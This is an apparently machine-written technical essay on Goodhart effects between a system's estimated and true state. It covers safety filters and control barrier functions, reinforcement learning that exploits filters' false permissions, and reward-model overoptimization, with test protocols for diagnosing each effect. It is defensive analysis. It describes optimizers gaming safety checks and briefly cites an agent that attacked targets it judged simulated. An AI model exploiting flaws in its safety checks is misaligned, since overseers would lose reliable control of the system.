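# Goodhart Effects Between a System's Estimated State and the True State

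## Estimated state, true state and the four Goodhart effects

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone relies on it for control. People now apply Goodhart's law to any measure that stands in for something else, such as exam marks for learning. In a robot, a vehicle or a software agent, the stand-in is the machine's estimate of its situation. The machine computes the positions of obstacles from sensors and models, and its safety checks usually run on these estimates. A guarantee about the computed positions is useful only to the extent that they match the real ones, and the match can get worse when a planner or a learning algorithm searches hard for behaviour that passes the checks.

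### A robot and a wall

Suppose a robot drives straight towards a wall. Its true state x is the set of facts that decide whether harm occurs, which here is just the true distance d to the wall. A laser rangefinder and software produce the state estimate x̂, here an estimated distance d̂. The estimation error is e = x̂ − x, so when e is positive, the robot is closer to the wall than estimated. A safety margin function h assigns each state a number that is zero or positive exactly when the state is safe. For the wall, h(x) = d.

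The robot also has a safety filter, a component that checks each proposed action and replaces it if it would lead to an unsafe state. The filter caps the robot's speed of approach at α times its estimated distance from the wall. With α at 0.5 per second, the robot may approach at up to 5 metres per second when the estimated distance is 10 metres, and at up to 0.5 metres per second when it is 1 metre. If the estimate is exact, the robot keeps slowing down as it approaches and never touches the wall.

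Now let the rangefinder read 20 centimetres too long, all the time. A robot that drives as fast as the filter allows follows

d(t) = −e + (d₀ + e)·exp(−αt),

where d₀ is the starting distance. From 10 metres it reaches the wall in a little under eight seconds, still moving at αe, or 10 centimetres per second. The estimated distance at that moment is 20 centimetres and the check passes. The speed cap reaches zero only where the estimate does, at the true distance −e, which is 20 centimetres past the wall. (A solid wall would stop the robot sooner. The edge of a stairwell would not.) Any moment when the estimate passes the check and the true state is unsafe is a false-safe event. An error of the opposite sign costs only usefulness, since the robot stops 20 centimetres short.

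This happens to real robots. In *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error*, Rober, Jia and How (2026) sent a four-legged Unitree Go2 through a field of obstacles while its odometry, the position it computes from its own motion, drifted. The robot hit an obstacle when it used a standard filter.

### What a safety proof establishes about the estimate

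The speed cap is a simple case of a control barrier function (CBF), a margin function h together with a rule that limits how fast h may fall. Ames, Coogan and colleagues (2019), in *Control Barrier Functions*, give the standard account. The safe set contains every state with h(x) ≥ 0, and it is forward invariant if every trajectory that starts inside it stays inside it. The function h is a CBF if at every state some available action u satisfies

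ḣ(x, u) ≥ −α(h(x)),

where ḣ is the rate of change of h and α(·) is a strictly increasing function with α(0) = 0. In words: the margin may shrink, but more and more slowly as it runs out, and at the boundary it may not shrink at all. For the wall, with α(h) = αh, the condition comes to "speed at most αd". The main theorem is that any Lipschitz continuous controller (one whose output changes at a bounded rate as the state changes) that satisfies the inequality everywhere makes the safe set forward invariant, provided the gradient of h does not vanish on the boundary. The set also attracts: a system that noise has knocked outside moves back towards it.

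*Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Molnar and colleagues, 2026) points out that most work on CBFs assumes the controller has the true state. Replacing x with x̂ in the controller leaves h as valid as before, because some controller could still keep the robot off the wall. But *On the Degree of Safety* (2026) stresses that forward invariance is a property of the closed loop under one particular controller, and the controller now running is a function of x̂. With the biased rangefinder, the robot violates the true inequality from the start, moving at 5.1 metres per second where the true distance allows 5.

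The proof establishes only that h(x̂) stays at or above zero if x̂ moves as the state does in the model. That condition may not hold. Van Wijk and colleagues write a typical estimator as the model's prediction plus a correction from each new measurement. The correction adds a term to the rate of change of h(x̂) that the standard proof does not include, and a sudden correction can push the estimate itself out of the safe set.

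To get from h(x̂) to h(x), we need a bound on the error. If the error never exceeds δ in size, and h changes by at most L per unit of change in the state, then h(x̂) ≥ 0 implies h(x) ≥ −Lδ. For the wall, L is 1, and the robot's resting place at −e is the worst case the bound allows. Treating the error as a disturbance to the action gives the same answer. Nanayakkara, Ames and Tabuada (2025), in *Safety Under State Uncertainty*, observe that a controller given a wrong estimate behaves like a correct controller with a disturbance added to its output. The robot's disturbance is an excess speed of αe. Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, gave conditions under which a bounded disturbance leaves a slightly larger set invariant. For a linear rule like the speed cap, the extra width is the disturbance's effect on ḣ divided by α, or αe/α = e. Robust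 CBFs tighten the inequality to compensate.

Everything now depends on δ, which must hold for the states the robot will visit under the controller that will actually run. A bound from last month's test drives covers only the states visited in those drives.

### Why an optimizer presses on a filter

A constant error of 20 centimetres is a calibration problem, which can be solved by measuring the error and subtracting it. The error is harder to correct when it depends on how the machine got where it is, and in particular on how hard some process searched for a high-scoring way to get there.

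Reinforcement learning is such a process. It improves a policy (a rule that maps states to actions) by trial and error on a reward. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proves a theorem about reinforcement learning with a perfect safety filter, which always outputs a safe action and leaves the policy's proposed action unchanged if it is already safe. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the system in the largest set of states from which it can avoid failure for ever. The theorem assumes that such a filter exists and does not change over time, that training starts inside the set, that rewards are bounded and that the dynamics are fixed. Under these assumptions, the system never fails during training, learning algorithms that converge on ordinary problems also converge with the filter, and the best policy learned through the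 filter earns as much reward as the best safe policy, provided it is run through the same filter afterwards.

The key step of the proof is that searching over all proposals and then filtering them is the same as searching over the filter's outputs, which for a perfect filter are exactly the safe actions. This equivalence holds for any fixed filter, so if the filter has false permissions, the search includes those as well. Training then tends towards the highest-reward behaviour that the filter permits, which uses a false permission wherever doing so increases reward. A policy that sees only x̂ cannot tell which readings are wrong, so it can pick out only the permissions that increase reward on average. For example, suppose the robot delivers parcels to a shelf on the wall and earns more reward for every centimetre closer it gets. It learns to creep up to the wall if its estimate is exact,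 but with the long reading it learns to drive into the wall, unless the collision loses it more reward than the closeness gains.

Designers choose whether the reward penalizes collisions. *FAITH* (2026), a method for training robots with many degrees of freedom, leaves safety out of the task reward so that the policy does not have to trade safety off against the task. Safety then affects the policy only through the filter. This is sensible if the filter is good, but if it wrongly permits an unsafe action, the reward contains no safety penalty to offset whatever the policy gains from that action.

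The policy doesn't need a description of the filter either. It adapts to the filtered game simply by training in it, as Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) note in *Turning Safety into Competence*. They extend the theorem to two competing robots, again with perfect filters and with both sides committed to safe actions.

Oh and colleagues tested two practical safety filters by training a simulated car on two tasks, with five random seeds per task. One filter simulated the result of each proposed action to check that the car could still stop, and there were no violations. The other used a neural network's estimate of safety and allowed some violations, though fewer than either of two comparison methods without a filter. It wrongly permitted actions because of the network's approximation error, not because x̂ was wrong. The violations were totalled over all of training, and the total doesn't show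 whether training pushed the policy towards these errors or the policy encountered them by chance.

There is some reason to expect the first, because learned filters tend to be least reliable in the states the task leads to. According to *How to Train Your Latent Control Barrier Function* (2025), the network that scores actions for safety learns mostly from a cautious backup policy, but in use it has to score task actions that were probably not in its training data. *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed* (2025) describes a simulated cart and pole that failed even though the safety policy had already taken over, and attributes the failure to the goal-seeking policy heading for states that the safety policy had seldom visited in pretraining. Cao and Bansal (2026) warn in *When World Models Lie* that when a filter is trained inside a learned world model, an optimistic model can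 make the filter overconfident, so that it intervenes too late.

### The four categories, restated for state estimates

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which optimization can break the link between a measure and what it stands for. In the paper's setting, a regulator has a goal G(s), which assigns a number to each state s, but must act on a metric M(s) instead. In the simplest case, the regulator permits only the states with M(s) ≥ c, for some threshold c.

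For a safety filter, G is h(x), M is h(x̂), and c is zero. An estimate depends on sensor noise and past measurements as well as on x, so s has to include both the true state and the contents of the estimator. In the wall example, M − G is e. Manheim and Garrabrant's regulator selects for M itself, whereas a robot's planner usually maximizes something else, such as speed, and only has to keep h(x̂) above zero. The plans it chooses therefore tend to lie close to the threshold, where a small estimation error can mean that the true state is unsafe.

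The simple model of the **regressional** effect is M = G + noise, with normally distributed noise. A state with a large M probably has both a large G and a lot of positive noise, so G is predictably below M. Choosing states by h(x̂) therefore also selects errors that raise h(x̂), even if the errors average zero over all states. A robot that takes one noisy reading at each of twenty stopping places, and picks the place whose reading shows the most room, has probably picked one where e is positive. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable for any inexact metric. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) proves that the amount of harm depends on how common extreme errors are.

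In the **extremal** effect, selection moves the system to states where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give two models. In the first, M = G(s) + G′(s), where G′ is the error left by a simplified model, small in the region that supplied the data and larger elsewhere. In the second, the relationship switches from G = M + p to G = M + q when the metric passes some value a. Their example is a wind gauge that reads low above its design speed. In terms of estimated and true state, h(x̂) tracks h(x) in the region where someone calibrated the estimator, and optimization moves the robot out of that region. In their second model the switch comes at high values of M. For a safety filter the dangerous region is more often at low values, because the task pulls the robot towards the boundary. For example, a rangefinder calibrated between one and ten metres may overestimate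 distance by 30 centimetres at close range, and a robot rewarded for parking near the wall will spend its time at close range.

The **causal** effect has three diagrams and no equation. In the diagrams, the regulator intervenes on a shared cause of the goal and metric, on a link in the chain between them, or on the metric directly, and the earlier correlation weakens or disappears. For state estimates, the system's own action changes which h(x̂) goes with a given h(x). For example, when the robot accelerates, its nose tips up, the laser passes over a low wall, and the rangefinder returns the distance to whatever is behind the wall.

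In **adversarial** Goodhart, a second agent with different goals causes the failure. In the simple model, the regulator's metric is M_R = G_R + X, where X is an irrelevant quantity. The agent knows this and selects beforehand for M_A = G_A·X. When the regulator later selects for high M_R, it favours high X, and among the states with high X, a high M_A goes with a high G_A, so the regulator's own selection serves the agent. In terms of state estimation, the agent creates the gap between h(x̂) and h(x), knowing that the filter will rely on h(x̂). For example, a vandal hangs a mirror on the wall, and the laser measures the longer, reflected path. The agent may work through any of the other three mechanisms, and it need not be an outsider. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) argues that a search through a rich enough space is bound to come across candidates that themselves behave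 as adversaries.

### Selecting and intervening

Regressional and extremal effects require only selection. The optimizer chooses among states that each have their own error, and choosing a state doesn't change its error. A causal effect requires an intervention, which does change the error.

Because a robot is always acting, distinguishing selection from intervention takes some care. Driving to a new place is an action, but it counts as selection if the error there would have been the same however the robot arrived. Selection changes which true states x occur but leaves the distribution of the error e given x the same, while intervention changes that distribution. A rangefinder that reads long at half a metre, whoever is driving, is a case of selection, and one that reads long because the robot is accelerating is a case of intervention. A fast approach to the wall can produce both effects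 at once, and separating them requires a test that holds the true state fixed and varies the action.

Under selection, a log of past errors remains correct for the states it covers, but the robot may now favour the unlucky entries or have left the covered region. Under intervention, the log can be wrong even about states it contains. For a related reason, Manheim (2018) argues in *Non-Adversarial Goodhart and AI Risks* that causal effects are harder to avoid by caution than the others, because an attempt to limit an action's impact relies on the same causal model that produced the mistake. He also distinguishes causal effects from ordinary errors about causes. A designer who misunderstands what drives the rangefinder's error, and then only selects on its readings, gets a regressional or extremal effect.

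Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the four effects tend to appear in roughly this order as optimization grows stronger: regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. This order looks doubtful for state estimates, because the robot's nose tips up the first time it accelerates, before any search, and the mirror causes estimation errors even in a robot with no planner.

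## Measuring the gap as optimization gets stronger

A test team can measure how well a filter's guarantee holds up by searching harder and harder against the same filter, and comparing the estimated margin with the true one at each level of search. For the robot and the wall, the steps are:

1. Obtain the true state from an instrument that shares no parts with the estimator, such as cameras on the ceiling. A second laser would not do, because the vandal's mirror would fool both. The clocks must also agree: at 5 metres per second, a lag of 20 milliseconds looks like an error of 10 centimetres.
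2. Run a baseline policy that nobody has tuned against the filter, such as a slow scripted approach. Record the mean of h(x̂) − h(x), which for the wall is the mean of e, and the false-safe rate, here the share of runs with at least one false-safe event.
3. Repeat at several optimization strengths, leaving the estimator and the filter unchanged. Strength can be the number of plans the planner compares (say 1, 10, 100 and 1,000), the number of training steps, or the divergence of the new policy from the baseline.
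4. Plot the gap and the true margin h(x) against strength, as separate curves.

The gap alone does not show whether harder search makes the robot safer, because it can grow by the same amount whether the true margin rises or falls. If harder search raises the chosen plan's estimated margin by 50 centimetres and its true margin by 30, the gap grows by 20 centimetres, but the robot is safer. If the estimated margin does not change and the true margin falls by 20 centimetres, the gap also grows by 20 centimetres, but the robot is less safe.

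### Benign, weak and strong effects

Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, formally define what can happen to a goal when cases are selected by a metric. They write M = G + ξ, where G is the goal and M the metric, as before, and ξ is the discrepancy between them. For a safety filter, ξ is the gap h(x̂) − h(x). Selection keeps only the cases with M > m, and optimization gets stronger as m rises towards the top of M's range.

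| Form | Correlation of G and M, given M > m | Mean of G, given M > m |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No Goodhart | stays positive | tends to G's highest possible value |
| Benign | tends to zero | tends to G's highest possible value |
| Weak | no condition | stays below some level short of the highest |
| Strong | no condition | tends to G's lowest possible value |

When the planner picks the plan with the largest estimated margin, a benign effect usually appears as a widening gap while the true margin keeps rising. Under a weak effect, the true margin stays short of its maximum however hard the planner searches. Under a strong effect, it approaches the worst possible value, so a strong effect also meets the condition for a weak one. These definitions describe limits, but a sweep stops at some finite strength. A true margin that has peaked and begun to fall might still settle at a middling value,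 which would make the effect weak but not strong. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) instead separates the two by correlation, which is near zero for weak effects and negative for strong ones.

If the planner maximizes speed instead, searching harder takes the robot closer to the wall, so the true margin falls even when the estimate is perfect. The concern is then whether the true margin falls faster than the estimated margin, h(x̂), and especially whether it drops below zero while h(x̂) does not.

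### The reward-model experiments

The best-known sweep of this kind comes from *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022), which studies language models. Developers often train a chatbot against a reward model, a network that predicts which of two responses a person would prefer. Asking people for their preferences at every stage of a sweep would be expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead and treated its "gold" scores as the truth. They had it label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of these to train proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Then they optimized a chatbot against each proxy and recorded both the proxy score, which corresponds to h(x̂), and the gold score, which corresponds to h(x).

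They optimized in two ways: best-of-n sampling, which generates n responses and keeps the one the proxy scores highest, and reinforcement learning. They measured strength by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which says how far the distribution of responses has moved from the original chatbot's. With d as the square root of that divergence, the gold score R followed

R = d(α − βd) for best-of-n, and
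R = d(α − β log d) for reinforcement learning,

where α and β are fitted coefficients (this α is unrelated to the one in the speed cap). The best-of-n curve rises from zero, peaks at d = α/2β and is back at zero at twice that distance, while the proxy score goes on rising. Gao and colleagues settled on this formula using data up to n = 1,000, a divergence of about 6 nats, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000, about 10 nats. Larger proxies had a smaller β. A proxy trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons hardly did better than chance.

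Reinforcement learning needed far more divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement. The two methods looked much more alike when plotted against the proxy score. Divergence is therefore a fair measure for comparing results within one optimization method, but a poor one for comparing a planner that samples candidates with a policy that learned by trial and error.

Gao and colleagues also interpreted their results using Manheim and Garrabrant's four categories. If the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and both the gold score and the noise are normally distributed, the expected gold score rises by a fixed fraction of every rise in the proxy score. They therefore attributed the shortfall in the initial slope, the α term, to regressional effects. Such noise can't make the gold score fall, so they attributed the fall, and most of the β term, to extremal effects, because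 the optimized responses no longer resembled the proxy's training data. They expected causal effects to look like regressional ones. For example, a proxy may reward length because informative answers tend to be long, and optimization then makes answers longer without making them more informative. They thought their models were too weak to produce adversarial effects and warned that the fitted curves might not hold for stronger models.

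This reading is reasonable, but it is an inference from the shape of two curves. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that noise with a different distribution could also produce a fall. A robot tester who sees the true margin start to fall also needs experiments that separate the possible causes.

Gao and colleagues computed the best-of-n divergence as log n − (n − 1)/n, but Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) later proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this is only an upper bound. For a model with two equally likely responses, the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69 nats, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. The formula is a close approximation when every possible response is very improbable, as with long texts, so the original curves are probably still accurate. It would be badly wrong for a planner that draws from a dozen stored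 manoeuvres, and there the gap is better plotted against the number of candidates.

The gold model was itself a learned network, but the rise and fall also appears with a real ground truth. *From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures whether answers to GSM8K mathematics problems are correct, and finds that accuracy under best-of-n rises and then falls as n grows. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that for best-of-n and two related methods the expected true reward has at most one peak, but its method for locating that peak needs samples of the true reward. If a robot's planner behaves the same way, more search won't reverse a fall in the true margin, and the estimate alone isn't enough to find where to stop.

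Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the amount of training data. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) proposes one. In its theory, the achievable gain grows as the square root of the smaller of two quantities, the divergence and the logarithm of the number of comparisons. With a 70-billion-parameter gold model and 600 to 300,000 comparisons, the peak gold score closely fitted the square-root-log curve (R² of 0.992 for the smallest proxy), although a plain logarithm fitted that proxy almost as well. On either curve, a large increase in data raises the peak gold score only a little.

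In *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026) trained language models to judge pairs of stories, some reasoning before the verdict and some answering directly. The reasoning judges agreed more often with a gold judge on a fixed set of stories. But when the judges were used to train story-writing models, the direct judges' writers reached a higher peak gold rating in seven of eight matched settings. In the 4-billion-parameter case, the reasoning judge's writer peaked at 803 and fell to 501 by the end of training, while the direct judge's writer peaked at 961. The two kinds of judge were also trained with different methods, so reasoning may not be the cause. Still, a ranking of state estimators by their error on logged drives could reverse in the same way once a planner optimizes against them.

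### Finding the cause

Before asking which Goodhart effect is at work, it helps to test whether estimation is the problem by giving the planner and the filter the true state from the ceiling cameras instead of the estimate. If the robot still hits the wall, estimation was not the cause, and the fault may lie in the margin function, the model of the brakes, or a filter that wrongly permits actions even with perfect information. If the collisions stop, the estimation error was necessary for the harm, though perhaps not sufficient. Weak brakes, for example, may stop the robot in time when distance readings are exact but not when they are too long. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes a comparable test of a software agent. Telling the model that its target was real did not lower the attack rate, although the model often still reasoned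 that its targets were simulated.

Measuring the chosen option again can show whether the gap is regressional. Suppose the robot picks the best of twenty stopping places, and the winning reading is 3.2 metres where the cameras measure 3.0. The tester keeps the choice and takes ten new readings of the same place. If they average 3.0, the extra 20 centimetres came from choosing a lucky reading, and the gap was regressional. This test works only if the new readings have new noise. An odometer that has drifted is still wrong a second later, so the gap remains and looks like a different kind of error. The problem is worse with learned estimators, because part of a network's error comes from which examples it happened to be trained on, and the network repeats that error at every reading. For these estimators, the equivalent of a fresh reading is one from a second network trained on separate data.

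To test for an extremal effect, the tester groups the readings by true state, here true distance, and compares the average error at each distance under the baseline and optimized policies. If the errors are the same but the policies visit the distances at different rates, the effect is extremal. Suppose the rangefinder is off by 30 centimetres within a metre of the wall and accurate elsewhere. A baseline robot that spends 10% of its time within that metre has a mean gap of 3 centimetres, and an optimized robot that spends 60% of its time there has a mean gap of 18 centimetres. If the close-range error also grows to 40 centimetres under the optimized policy, the mean gap is 24 centimetres. The extra time near the wall then accounts for 15 centimetres of the 21-centimetre increase, and the larger error accounts for the other 6.

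The comparison needs fresh readings, because the original readings of places the planner picked tend to be too long at every distance. It also needs states that both policies visit, so someone has to place the robot by hand in states the baseline never reaches. The result depends on how the tester defines the state. If the tester matches states on distance alone, an error due to acceleration appears as a change in the error at a given distance, and so counts as causal. The same error appears as a change in which states the robot visits if the tester includes acceleration in the state.

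A causal effect should disappear when the error is measured with a sensor that the policy cannot affect. For the robot whose nose tips up when it accelerates, that sensor could be a laser on a levelled mount, recording during the same runs as the ordinary one. If the ordinary laser's error grows under the optimized policy and the levelled laser's does not, the robot's motion is the likely cause. The comparison should use each laser's change in error from the baseline, since the levelled laser may have a smaller error just because it is a better laser. Both lasers should also have the same close-range fault, or the comparison will mix a causal effect with an extremal one.

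**Frozen responses.** To test for an adversarial effect, the tester records the other agent's actions during the baseline runs and replays them unchanged against the optimized policy. If the gap shrinks, the other agent had been responding to the policy. That response need not be hostile, since a pedestrian who politely steps aside may block the laser by doing so. The test also can't detect an adversary who prepared in advance. If a vandal put a mirror on the wall before the baseline runs, the replay includes the mirror, and only runs without the vandal's interference would reveal its effect.

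When two effects interact, the reductions from removing each one can also add up to more than the whole gap. Suppose closeness to the wall alone adds 30 centimetres to the gap and the tipped nose alone adds 10, but together they add 60, because the rangefinder's close-range fault gets worse when the beam meets the wall at a slant. Levelling the laser removes 30 centimetres, and correcting the close-range fault removes 50. Both figures are correct, but they total 80 centimetres, so neither is that effect's share of the gap. The tester has to run all four combinations of the two effects and report the interaction separately.

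### Do the categories hold up?

Overlaps like these have led to the objection that the categories aren't distinct. Gao and colleagues treat causal Goodhart as a generalization of regressional Goodhart. Authors also use the names differently. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) defines the regressional effect as a correlation that degrades under optimization pressure, which is closer to what Manheim and Garrabrant call extremal. It defines the extremal effect as the point past which more optimization makes the true outcome worse, which describes a curve rather than a mechanism.

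Mateusz, writing on the forum LessWrong for the research group Convergence Analysis, proposes sorting failures by what the optimizer got wrong about cause and effect. It may have the wrong structure (which variables influence which), the wrong function (how strongly, or in what shape) or the wrong randomness (how the chance components vary). Each error can arise because the optimizer learned the relationship wrongly, because conditions changed after it learned, or because its own actions broke the relationship. In this scheme, causal Goodhart is an error of structure, extremal Goodhart is an error of function, and adversarial Goodhart is one way conditions can change between learning and use. Regressional Goodhart fits less well. Mateusz defines it as an action affecting the measurement by a route that bypasses the target, which makes the robot with the tipped nose a regressional case.

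The alternative is useful for repairing a model because it identifies the part that needs changing. The four tests work for diagnosis whichever labels are used. Each test holds something fixed and measures how the gap changes. The result determines the remedy, which could be averaging more readings, recalibrating where the robot now drives, leveling the laser, or keeping the other agent from influencing the sensor.

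### How many runs are enough

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of n independent runs without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper confidence bound of about 3/n. So 1,000 clean runs show only that the rate is below about 0.3%. A fleet making 10,000 deliveries a day could have nearly 30 false-safe events a day and still be consistent with that result. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes about three million clean runs.

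The runs have to be independent. A thousand approaches to one wall with one rangefinder are not, because they share that rangefinder's errors, and successive moments within a run are even less independent. Each optimization strength also needs its own runs, because stronger optimization produces a different policy. Measuring the mean gap takes far fewer runs. With a thousand independent runs, its standard error is about 3% of the run-to-run standard deviation. But the mean can be small even when a few large errors cause the damage.

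Choosing a policy because it passed the test also invalidates the bound. Suppose a team trains twenty policies that each fail in 0.3% of runs and tests each one 1,000 times. The chance that at least one policy has no failures in testing is about 64%. If the team deploys that policy because of its test result, it has selected a lucky result, much as the robot selected a lucky reading. The team needs a new set of runs on the chosen policy before it can apply the 3/n rule.

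## Selecting among noisy estimates

In a standard model from control engineering, nothing the robot does can change its estimation error. If searching harder still widens the gap between estimated and true margins in this model, selection must be the cause, because the robot has no way of intervening on the error.

### A system whose controls cannot affect the error

In the model, the state at step k moves linearly and the sensors measure it linearly:

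x(k+1) = A x(k) + B u(k) + w(k),
y(k) = C x(k) + v(k).

Here u is the control, y is the measurement, w is a disturbance such as wheel slip, v is the sensor noise, and A, B and C are fixed matrices. The estimator runs the same equations and moves the result towards each new measurement:

x̂(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L(y(k) − C x̂(k)).

The gain L sets how much a measurement counts. The Kalman filter, the standard estimator of this kind, uses the gain that makes the error variance as small as possible. To get the error at the next step, subtract the first equation from the third and replace y(k) with C x(k) + v(k):

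e(k+1) = A x̂(k) + B u(k) + L(C x(k) + v(k) − C x̂(k)) − A x(k) − B u(k) − w(k)
= (A − LC) e(k) + L v(k) − w(k).

The term B u(k) appears once with each sign, so it cancels. For the robot and the wall, the state is the distance, the control is the speed of approach, and A and C are both 1. If the laser noise has a standard deviation of 20 centimetres and wheel slip adds 5 centimetres per step, the best gain is about 0.22, and the error settles at a standard deviation of about 11 centimetres, whatever the speed of approach.

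The cancellation needs an exact model. If the estimator uses a slightly wrong matrix B̂, a term (B̂ − B)u(k) remains and the error depends on how hard the robot drives. The noise must also be independent of the control, which it isn't if fast driving shakes the laser. And A − LC must be stable, meaning all its eigenvalues are smaller than 1 in magnitude, or old errors grow instead of dying out. In the wall example, each step multiplies the error by 1 − 0.22 = 0.78, so about 8% of an initial error remains after ten steps. A stable filter doesn't remove a constant bias. If a rangefinder always reads 20 centimetres long, it adds 20L centimetres to the error at each step, and the mean error settles at 20L/L, or 20 centimetres.

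The cancellation alone does not prove that no controller can influence the error of the best possible estimate. Georgiou and Lindquist (2011), in *The Separation Principle in Stochastic Control, Redux*, call this inference a common mistake in the early literature. A nonlinear control law makes the measurements non-Gaussian, so a proof must also rule out that a controller could extract extra information that way. This is easy in discrete time because each control depends only on measurements that have already arrived. The estimator can therefore subtract the control's known effect from the next measurement and recover what an uncontrolled system would have produced. The proof takes considerably more work in continuous time.

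Under these conditions, an error log from cautious test drives is also valid for an aggressive policy. If a planner compares a thousand approaches to the same wall from the same estimate, every predicted distance contains the same error, so the plans rank as they would without it. Selection can favour lucky errors only if the errors differ between the options, as they do when each plan passes a different obstacle.

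### Acting as if the estimate were true

*Dual effect, certainty equivalence, and separation in stochastic control* (Bar-Shalom and Tse, 1974) studies when a controller can ignore its own influence on uncertainty. A control has a dual effect if it changes how accurately the state can be estimated, as well as the state itself. One example is walking closer to read a sign, which *State-Dependent Observation Noise Reintroduces Epistemic Value in Linear-Gaussian Active Inference* (Corva, 2026) uses to illustrate a sensor whose noise depends on position. The control has no dual effect of second order if the covariance of the estimation error, given the measurements and controls so far, does not depend on the past controls. The linear model above meets this condition because the Kalman filter computes the covariance from A, C and the noise variances alone.

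Certainty equivalence holds when the best controller under uncertainty is the best controller under perfect information, with the true state replaced by its mean given the data. (Separation is the looser property that the best controller needs only that mean from the data.) Bar-Shalom and Tse's theorem covers systems with linear dynamics, any measurement function, and a quadratic cost, which is a weighted sum of squares of the state and the control effort. In these systems, certainty equivalence holds for every choice of weights if and only if the control has no dual effect of second order. The "if" direction follows because the expected future cost splits into a part that depends on the estimated state and a weighted sum of future error variances. If the control cannot change the variances, it can only reduce the first part, which the certainty-equivalent control minimizes.

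The other direction is false. *Dual Effect, Certainty Equivalence and Separation Revisited* (Derpich and Yüksel, 2022) gives a counterexample in which certainty equivalence holds even though the control affects later estimation error. Bar-Shalom and Tse had argued that the certainty-equivalent control changes with the weight on control effort while the variance part does not, so one control could minimize both for every weight only if the variance part were constant. This argument fails when the estimated state is zero, because the certainty-equivalent control is then zero for every weight. In the counterexample, the state starts with mean zero, and the sensor returns nothing at odd steps and only the state's sign at even steps. A push at step 1 shifts the state away from zero, which makes its sign easier to guess in advance and so less informative. The push therefore affects the later error,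 but the best push is zero, as certainty equivalence prescribes.

Derpich and Yüksel also weakened the sufficient condition for certainty equivalence. The estimation error only has to be unaffected by policies in some set that contains the best policy and the certainty-equivalent one. They give the example of a sensor that is exact while the state is within some limit M and noisy outside it. A large enough action would push the state past M and degrade the estimate, but no sensible policy does that. *Separated design of encoder and controller for networked linear quadratic optimal control* (Rabi, Ramesh and Johansson, 2014) had already found certainty equivalence alongside a dual effect in systems where an encoder compresses the sensor data before the controller gets it. Certainty equivalence can fail in these systems when the designer restricts the encoder or the controller. *Dual Effect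 and Certainty Equivalence Revisited for a Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem* (Wang, Ju and Hjalmarsson, 2026) studies a sensor that measures an unknown parameter multiplied by the input. It proves that the certainty-equivalent input can still be best at a single planning step, provided the expected future cost does not depend on the input.

These results are sometimes a reason to design the estimator and the controller separately, but they don't justify running a safety filter on the estimate. A quadratic cost penalizes a robot equally for being 20 centimetres too close to its target or 20 centimetres too far away, but when the target is a wall, only the first error causes a collision. If a controller holds the estimated distance to the wall at zero and the error is symmetric around zero, the robot is past the wall's surface half the time, however low its average cost is. *Sub-optimality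 bounds for certainty equivalent policies in partially observed systems* (Bozkurt, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) extends the analysis to nonlinear systems, where certainty equivalence is generally not optimal, and uses the estimator's expected error to bound the loss, which is again measured in average cost.

### The plan with the best estimate

A planner compares N plans, each passing a different obstacle and each with its own estimation error, and takes the one with the largest estimated margin. We measure margins relative to the average plan and assume the true margins G are normal with mean 0 and variance τ². We also assume the errors ξ are normal with mean 0 and variance σ², independent of the true margins and of each other. The estimated margin M = G + ξ then has variance τ² + σ².

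For two independent normal variables, the expected share of each in their sum is its share of the variance:

E[ξ | M] = σ²/(τ² + σ²) · M and E[G | M] = τ²/(τ² + σ²) · M.

The largest of the N estimates is on average √(τ² + σ²)·c(N), where c(N) is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws: about 1.54 for ten draws, 2.51 for a hundred and 3.24 for a thousand. Putting this in for M gives

expected shortfall = σ²/√(τ² + σ²) · c(N),
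expected true margin = τ²/√(τ² + σ²) · c(N).

With τ = 1 metre and σ = 0.5 metres, the winning plan's margin is overestimated by 0.34 metres at N = 10, 0.56 at N = 100 and 0.72 at N = 1,000. Its true margin also rises, from 1.38 to 2.24 to 2.90 metres. The overestimate is always a fifth of the estimate. Since c(N) grows only about as fast as √(2 ln N), both the overestimate and the true margin rise more and more slowly. Majka and El-Mhamdi would call this effect benign.

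Decision analysts call the shortfall the optimizer's curse, after *The optimizer's curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006), which showed that people who take value estimates at face value and choose the option with the highest estimate should expect disappointment, even if every estimate is unbiased. Smith and Winkler (2007) later corrected some of the paper's numbers because their simulation had contained an error. In the corrected results, the disappointment is still smaller when the true values of the options are further apart. The formula above behaves in the same way. If all thousand plans had the same true margin, τ would be zero and luck alone would make the winner's estimate 1.62 metres too high.

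Errors that the plans share don't count towards the shortfall, because they are the same whichever plan is chosen. If 80% of the error variance comes from a common source, such as the robot's uncertainty about its own position, only the remaining 0.2σ² belongs in the formula, and the shortfall at N = 1,000 drops from 0.72 to 0.16 metres. The common error remains and may be large, but searching more plans doesn't increase it. Slight variations on one route also share much of their error, so treating a thousand of them as N = 1,000 independent draws overstates the strength of the search.

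### The fastest plan that passes the check

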